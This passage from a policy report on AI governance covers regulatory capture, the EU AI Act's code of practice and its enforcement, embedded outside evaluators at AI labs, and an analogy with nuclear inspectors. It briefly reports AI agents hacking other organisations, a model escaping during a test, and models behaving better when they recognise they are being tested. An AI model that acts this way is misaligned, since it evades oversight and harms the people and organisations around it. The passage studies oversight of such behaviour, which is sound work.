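Thomas Metcalf made nearly the opposite complaint in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), warning that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites his reasons for thinking AI especially vulnerable to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists the likely harms as entrenched incumbents, less competition and unjust barriers for smaller developers.

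The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in a theory of regulation. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, while bootleggers supported them because the bans brought them customers. The comparison implies that people who sincerely fear AI can provide cover for companies that want protection from competitors.

Critics who want stronger regulation also fault the safety movement for helping industry. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes most safety efforts as voluntary and industry-led. It argues that concern about existential risk ended up strengthening the government's ties to technology companies. Its example is Scale AI, a supplier to AI developers, which worked with government safety institutes to set testing standards.

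Ball argues for private governance partly because he fears regulatory capture. He expects a central AI regulator to attract pressure from the labs and from established groups whose income AI threatens, including schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies. Even without corruption, such groups could use the regulator to keep AI out of their fields. His alternative is the scheme of private certifying bodies that developers could choose to join.

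Private regulators can be captured too. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a related system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which AI companies would buy regulatory services from private firms that the government oversees. They acknowledge that a regulator may help companies cheat on the government's goals to win their business. They hope that a government can supervise five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. This advantage largely disappears at the frontier, where only a handful of developers need supervision.

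The two charges assume that the labs want different things. If strict safety rules protected OpenAI, Google and Meta from competitors, the three companies should have welcomed SB 1047, but they opposed it. Only three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed using AI policy against competitors, and two of those three doubted that it mattered. One said AI companies were not yet trying to build protected markets, and the other thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

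A law that only requires what the largest companies already do can accommodate them and also keep out smaller competitors. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, so that they avoid further spending while competitors have to catch up. Suppose the required staff and audits cost $2 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue may already employ the staff, and even the full cost would be only 0.01% of its revenue. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to spend a fifth of it. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because its revenue threshold exempts small developers from its main duties.

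An accusation of capture can also serve the accuser's interests. Wei and colleagues suspect that some companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, make such accusations for their own benefit. They also cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped justify deregulating taxis and other hired cars.

### Whether the findings amount to capture

Carpenter and Moss ask for a definition of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it, and evidence that industry deliberately helped to cause the shift. In AI, even the definition is contested. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts who named 14 goals for regulation, including harm prevention, innovation and legal certainty, and a rule can serve one goal at the expense of another. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a government has adopted them.

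The studies of publications and comments cannot show a shift in policy, since neither follows a rule from its first draft to its final text. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues about companies trying to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold for advanced ones. This is evidence of direct lobbying rather than influence through researchers. Anderljung's admission about the 2023 joint paper comes closer to evidence of such influence than anything in these studies, but he did not blame the labs for the paper's weakness.

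Metcalf's charge has less support in the American record so far, because the largest companies fought the stricter California bill and the weaker bill largely spared small developers. He warns about what captured safety rules could do in future, and his warning would apply more strongly to a licensing regime if the first licence holders had helped write its terms.

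## Europe's code of practice: rules drafted with developers and backed by fines, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders can trace how the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI changed while companies were lobbying over it, because its drafters published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final version in July 2025. Developers took part in the drafting, and since August 2026 a regulator has been able to fine them for breaking the underlying law.

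### The law and the code

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Every company that offers such a model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two California bills.

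The Act doesn't specify how many tests are enough, for instance, or who should run them. The code covers such details, and signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

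Europe's AI Act came before the code, whereas California's legislators started from policies the companies had already written. A weak code therefore could not replace the Act's duties, but it could still lead the regulator to accept very little as compliance.

### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

In September 2024 the Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 13 experts to lead four working groups and write the code. Euronews (2025) reports that some 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops. Model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters.

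Nine of the code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs wrote its chapter on safety and security. The three chairs among them were Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had publicly supported SB 1047. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of Britain's AI Security Institute. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the nine describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Governance researchers therefore had unusual influence over this chapter, so it is a better test of whether their work accommodates frontier labs than most think tank reports are.

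### What the safety chapter took from company policies

The final chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), takes much of its structure from the companies' scaling policies. Each signatory writes a safety and security framework. It then works through the following steps for each advanced model:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
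2. It defines tiers of risk, based on what the model can do, and evaluates the model against them.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error.
4. It continues to develop, release or use the model only if the risk is acceptable.
5. It sends the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on the model with its results and reasoning.

The chapter also has the same main weakness as the scaling policies, since the company sets the risk tiers and decides what is acceptable. But the company must justify those choices to the AI Office, which can disagree. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause but remained a signatory of the code. It was therefore still committed in Europe not to proceed if it judged the risk unacceptable, though it kept considerable freedom in making that judgement.

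Simeon Campos, who had criticised the first scaling policies for ignoring ordinary risk management, described the code as a very comprehensive risk management text in his talk *The EU Code of Practice*. The code addresses one of his 2023 objections by requiring companies to search systematically for risks beyond the four listed, but it does not meet his demand for numerical limits on the probability of a catastrophe.

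### How the text changed

Some of the changes between drafts reduced what companies would have to do.

| Provision | Earlier drafts | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | A systemic risk in the first draft; only a risk for possible consideration in the third | Companies must look for risks to fundamental rights but need not always treat discrimination as systemic |
| Outside assessment before release | In the third draft, required unless the company could show that the model was safe enough | Required unless the model is as safe as a comparable one, or the company searches and finds no qualified evaluator |
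| Performance indicators | Planned at first; dropped in the third draft | None |
| Safety commitments | 16 in the third draft | 10 |

The fall from 16 commitments to 10 is less significant than it looks, because the drafters merged several of them. They moved outside assessment, for example, from its own commitment into the rules on evaluation.

The change to the list of risks caused the loudest protest. Fortune (2025) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, met the AI Office with other former negotiators in March 2025. He left optimistic that the drafters could reverse the changes, but they reversed them only in part. The drafters did have a legal reason for a shorter list, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants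 on a large scale.

The new exception for outside assessment also has a practical justification, because few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. A rule that nobody could follow would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. But a company that dislikes outside testing now benefits if its search for an evaluator fails. To limit this incentive, the code requires companies to start searching early, which could include a public call for applicants.

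The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says participants should not expect performance indicators in the final version, and it strengthens the reporting commitments instead. Losing the indicators makes the AI Office's own judgement more important, because a regulator can check an indicator easily but needs engineers to tell whether a long report describes good tests.

### The complaint about access

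Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German organisation LobbyControl investigated the drafting of the code. In April 2025 they reported, based on lobby papers and interviews with participants, that technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a lobby paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The American government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code.

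The complaints became more specific as the drafting neared its end. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of holding bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and showing only them a late version of the text. That month the two campaign groups prepared a complaint about conflicts of interest for the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said the Commission had not answered their original criticism.

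The drafters replied publicly about the process as a whole. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) wrote that they tried to make it as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible, and they invited further written criticism from all participants. This fairly describes the published drafts, but it does not answer a complaint about meetings that other participants could not attend.

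The Commission defended the developers' involvement by saying that it made the code usable. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A critic could quote this as an admission of accommodation, though Virkkunen was also trying to persuade companies to sign a voluntary document and had every reason to make it appeal to them.

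Industry did not think it controlled the drafting. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, complains that members of civil society were leading the working groups and might produce overly prescriptive and even dangerous rules. Complaints from both sides make it less plausible that the companies simply dictated the text, though they don't prove that the process was balanced.

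The evidence of capture, by Carpenter and Moss's standard, is stronger than a list of meetings but weaker than the California committee's account of SB 53. Companies demanded a lighter code and had better access than other participants, and some provisions became lighter. No official document attributes those changes to industry opposition, and the drafters had their own reasons for at least two of them. To show that the late access mattered, critics would need the version the companies saw and their comments on it.

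### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters of the code, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

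Any concessions the companies had won were not enough for Meta, which refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The other companies' signatures show that they found the code tolerable. They could have signed even if they found it burdensome, because refusing would have left them with the same legal duties and less certainty about how to meet them.

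### From dialogue to formal requests

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime it held technical compliance dialogues with developers. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as "a first tool of choice" and says formal powers may follow where dialogue is not enough. Ayres and Braithwaite recommended a similar sequence. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in these dealings, calls the supervision of that first year "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

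In 2026 the EU also passed a simplification law, the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems that are part of a regulated product. It did not delay enforcement against general-purpose models. However, models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

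The new powers took effect just after the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three other organisations. The Commission escalated its response in steps. On 1 August, Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) described discussions with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that by October the office had sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the voluntary documents insufficient.

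The first requests to developers of advanced models covered security, including protection against theft by people or by other AI systems. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), they also covered what access outside evaluators had, what the companies did about the evaluators' recommendations, and how the companies monitored models after release. More than 30 AI companies received separate questions about copyright.

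On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had not fined any developer under these rules.

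| Rung | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Hold compliance dialogues, accept voluntary documents | Since August 2025 |
| Formal request | Demand information and documents | Since 24 August 2026 |
| Inspection | Demand access to a model and evaluate it | None |
| Corrective order | Require a developer to reduce a risk | None |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
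| Market ban | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |

The EU therefore has a nearly complete pyramid on paper but has used only its two lowest levels. Under the theory, most cases should end near the base, so this is not a failure in itself. Four months is also too short to tell whether the regulator rarely needs the upper levels or is afraid to use them.

### Whether the top sanctions are credible

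A company with sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies the same maximum to a developer that withholds requested information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. SB 53's maximum of $1 million would be very small for a company of this size.

Even the maximum European fine is small compared with what a developer could gain by winning a race with its rivals. Three per cent of a year's sales equals about 11 days of sales. The law uses the previous year's sales, so if a company's sales have since tripled, the maximum is less than four days of current sales. A developer might well pay that to release a model weeks before its rivals.

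A market ban could cost far more. If a developer made a fifth of its sales in the EU, losing that market for six months would cost it a tenth of its annual sales. SB 53 gives California no comparable power. But a ban would also take the model away from European businesses that depend on it and anger the US government. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences. European researchers and campaign groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve", arguing that the regime's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases.

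### Detecting violations

The European Commission's inspection powers are unusually strong. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so the company can't see what the inspectors are testing. Outside experts can carry out the inspections after the Commission has checked them for shared staff, ownership or resources, and for contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months.

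These powers help only if the AI Office finds out about problems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports Benifei's complaint that the EU learned about the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. The code calls for signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. OpenAI may have thought this provision did not apply to models under test, or the AI Office may have been told privately without Benifei's knowledge.

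The same uncertainty affects the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers an escape during a test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission's argument fails, EU law will have a gap similar to the one in SB 53.

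Staffing is another limit. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 employees, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal for active enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

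### Repeated dealings

Europe meets this condition better than the American states do. The AI Office has dealt with the same few developers since before the code took effect, and it chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the code. Developers must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so contact starts before release. Under SB 53, developers mostly publish documents and file reports, and they have far less continuing discussion with officials.

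Such regular contact also risks cultural capture. The formal requests of August and October are mildly reassuring, because the AI Office still demanded more after a year of friendly dialogue.

### Stopping harm before it happens

Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. But under the July regulation, the Commission can keep a model off the market, even before opening proceedings, if it finds an apparent violation and an urgent risk of serious damage. California has no equivalent power, since SB 53 leaves companies to make release decisions under their own frameworks.

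This power is most useful when the danger comes from selling a model in Europe. It does little against a model that escapes during testing in California, or one whose weights users have already downloaded. The Commission would also have to recognise the danger in time, perhaps from a report the developer submits only at release.

### Third parties without a seat

The EU's Scientific Panel of 60 experts is one of several channels for outside views, and it can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. It held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October 2026. All members have signed confidentiality declarations. According to the European Commission, they include Bengio, Samwald and Anderljung, so some of the people who wrote the safety chapter now advise on its enforcement. They know the text better than almost anyone, but they may be slow to conclude that it isn't working.

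The AI Office also runs a secure channel for whistleblowers, open to people who work with AI developers. This seems broader than SB 53's whistleblower rules, although a reporting channel does not in itself protect people from dismissal. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a public tool for complaints about AI systems. Complaints about the underlying models have a separate channel, which is for companies that build products on them. If such a company's complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear its views before closing the case.

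A public interest group has no such right. It also has no part in the compliance dialogues, has no general access to the reports that developers send to the AI Office, and cannot prosecute a developer under the Act if the Commission does nothing. It cannot seek fines under California's law either, since only the attorney general can.

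## Outside evaluators: access, terms and independence, 2023 to 2026

Public interest groups have no role in dealings between Europe's regulator and the developers, but a few private organisations work inside the labs. METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, test unreleased models, read internal documents and publish part of what they find. They mostly get access because a lab invites them, so the lab has a large say in what they see and what they can publish.

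### How an outside evaluation works

In early 2023, METR tested GPT-4 shortly before OpenAI released it. METR had an earlier version than the one OpenAI later sold, and it could not train the model further to see what else the model could do.

Later evaluations covered the companies' own safety arguments as well as their models. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR cautioned at the time that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. For a wider report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see non-public evidence about their safeguards.

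Typically, the company and the evaluator first agree on a question, a period and a list of materials, and the evaluator promises confidentiality. METR sorts what it learns into six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing. After the evaluation, the company reads a draft and marks what it wants removed.

The terms can change quickly. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published on 20 October under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Sixteen days later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared under a newer agreement. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz,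 2026) sets out the terms of those agreements.

| Evaluation | What the evaluator could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on four companies, May 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning, non-public evidence | Each company approved the non-public evidence about it |
| METR's review of one section of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto or redact anything, and did neither |
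| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, staff interviews and a private risk report | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this and say whether it mattered |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, staff | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

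None of these terms gave the evaluator a say in what the company did next.

Government institutes have also relied on agreements with the companies. Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States set up a counterpart inside its standards agency, NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Neither institute can order a company to hold a model back. Yew and Judge cite reporting that the British institute often does not disclose its results or whether a company acted on them, and that it gives security and intellectual property as the reasons. The public can therefore learn less from a government test than from one by a private group such as METR.

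### Whether evaluations steer regulators

Yew and Judge base their argument on legal scholar Tim Wu's theory that people can reduce the burden of a law either by avoiding it, for example by making violations harder to detect, or by getting it changed, usually through lobbying. They argue that AI evaluations can be a way to get laws changed.

Yew and Judge describe a loop in which companies write policies that depend on evaluations, then support research to improve the evaluations. Universities and government institutes join in, which gives the tests scientific authority. That authority makes the companies' voluntary policies look adequate, and the next step seems to be more research instead of a law. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire has nothing to consume. They also compare the evaluators to credit rating agencies, which had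 a reason to rate bonds generously because the banks selling them paid for the ratings.

The industry's description of outside testing fits part of this account. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the largest developers, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm or supplement their internal teams' work, leaving the developer to decide when that is.

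Even if companies have no influence over evaluators, a test with no agreed consequence cannot stop a release. If an evaluator finds that a model gives amateurs real help with a biological weapon, and neither a contract nor a law specifies what happens next, the company can fix the problem, dispute the method or release the model anyway. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the whole effort "may not amount to much" if the findings have little effect on real decisions.

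Defenders reply that evaluations produce public facts, which critics and lawmakers can use even if the company ignores them. Some lawmakers want to build on the evaluators' work. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators, and that some proposals in Congress would license the evaluators themselves. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to an AI Office workshop on evaluators who work inside companies. If the main function of evaluations is to keep rules voluntary, they are failing at it. Yew and Judge could still answer that companies remain in a strong position under mandatory evaluation if they helped decide what counts as a good evaluation.

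### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a person-year of work. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

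METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year and lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

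Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

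Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because a recipe for faster AI research would be valuable to every rival and could make the race worse. But the redactions removed the material an outsider would need to disagree with METR, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned about this problem in September, arguing that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant's opinion is useful to people who never see the books because accountants follow common standards. Without such standards, an evaluator's verdict is less useful unless others can see the evidence.

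The assessment did reveal something the public could not have found out alone. Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative, especially since the uncertainty was many times larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2.

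In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, so the filing does not show that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

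The comparison with rating agencies fits this record badly. In May 2026 METR had already said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and had criticised the report's use of a staff survey. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access. This is only one company and one evaluator, but a critic who thinks evaluators are captured would expect the opposite. Other people also used the results, as defenders predicted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's estimate as a sign that time was running out and named stopping the labs as one possible response.

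The case does less to answer the objection about consequences, because METR's findings did not oblige Anthropic to correct its August report, slow its research or strengthen its safeguards.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The alleged reason was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the three had been involved in the hack investigation.

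The two sides disagree about why OpenAI fired the three researchers. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

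Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job and that nobody explained what he had done wrong. The researchers' open letter says that Balesni, who worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

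Both accounts could be partly true. A company that gives an evaluator access can still reasonably control which documents leave the company and how, and an employee can break such a rule while trying to help an investigation. Settling the matter would require seeing the messages and the policy.

The dismissals could hurt outside evaluation whichever side is right. An evaluator with a few months inside a large company depends on employees to point out where to look, as Braithwaite's mine inspectors did. The researchers said in their letter that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI a week earlier. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not mention private evaluators, so it offers employees little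 reassurance about talking to them.

OpenAI's November agreements limit how evaluators can use conversations with its employees. Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule helps prevent evaluators from publishing rumours. But if an employee warns Apollo about something only OpenAI can document, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

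### The embedded evaluator and the Forum's five conditions

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access close to that of an employee. The argument for embedding is that testing a finished model can miss dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and the danger often depends on how the company monitors the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better.

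In September 2026 Amodei made embedded evaluators an early step in his plan to slow frontier AI development, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the evaluators themselves, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Stephen Casper and Arvind Narayanan, who are on different sides of the dispute over evidence. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access.

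Their first condition is independence. Frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds, and the evaluator should keep full editorial control. METR, which is funded by donations, meets the financial part of this condition in its work with Anthropic. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, is a harder case. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

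The signatories also want several evaluators with different expertise, who can say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. Both labs have started to involve several evaluators. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and OpenAI chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

The letter goes further on transparency than either company's known terms. It says evaluators should be able to disclose their methods, their access and the terms of the agreement, and speak to the board without anyone filtering what they say. The company could redact evidence only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's redactions in November probably fall within intellectual property, so a company could still withhold that much under the letter's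 rules.

Under the fourth condition, companies should not retaliate against evaluators for an unflattering result, and evaluators need funding that continues after such a result and protection from lawsuits. The condition does not cover employees who talk to evaluators, although the last condition includes candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The OpenAI dismissals became public two weeks after the Forum published the letter.

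The fifth condition is access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. OpenAI's agreements fall well short of this. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, or two person-years if all work full time, and will see selected models and records. METR will study a single training run, the largest of its kind at OpenAI so far, though it can set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz calls the evaluators credible and credits OpenAI with inviting them voluntarily, but he says the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the terms unacceptable.

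The Forum had already published a more detailed standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in it. Its employment check misses people who recently left a lab, consulted for one or are waiting for a job offer from one. More seriously, he argues, the standard cannot deal with the hope of being invited back. An evaluator who needs access next year has a reason to be gentle now, even if the lab doesn't pay it. METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that an evaluator can resist this pressure, though it is less clear that a newer organisation with one client would.

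Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so a group that now evaluates OpenAI leads the body that sets the standards. Transluce's expertise makes it an obvious candidate for both jobs, but the arrangement resembles the one Yew and Judge describe, in which the people who make the standards depend on the companies for their work.

As written, the five conditions don't require a company to act when an evaluator finds a serious problem, so a company could meet all of them and still release the model immediately. The signatories call their list incomplete, want governments or other bodies to codify and enforce such conditions, and say that embedded evaluation should supplement other oversight, not replace it.

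### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Bak-Coleman points out that the embedded evaluator closely resembles the resident inspector in nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs these inspectors, normally stations at least two at each power plant, and limits how long each can stay at one site. Industry pays for much of this through fees, but an operator that dislikes a report cannot cancel its fee or choose another inspector. A regulated company's freedom to withdraw funding is therefore more of a problem than the funding itself.

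Federal rules also settle several points that METR and Apollo have to negotiate. A plant must give inspectors the same immediate access as its regular employees, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. An operator may not punish a worker for taking a safety concern to the Commission. If Korbak had worked at a reactor and spoken to a resident inspector, he could have brought a legal claim, though he might not have won.

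A resident inspector reports violations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and cannot personally shut down a reactor. The NRC can fine the operator or modify, suspend or revoke its licence. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept in the control room. An embedded evaluator who finds a comparable problem can tell the company and, subject to redaction, the public. The EU's AI Office has powers closer to the NRC's but does not station staff inside the labs.

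The Commission did not always use its legal powers firmly. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an early inspection, then let the plant run until February 2002. Workers later found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The Commission's inspector general concluded that staff had waited largely to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown. Resident inspectors worked at the plant during the years when the corrosion spread.

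## Two federal bills in the United States, 2026

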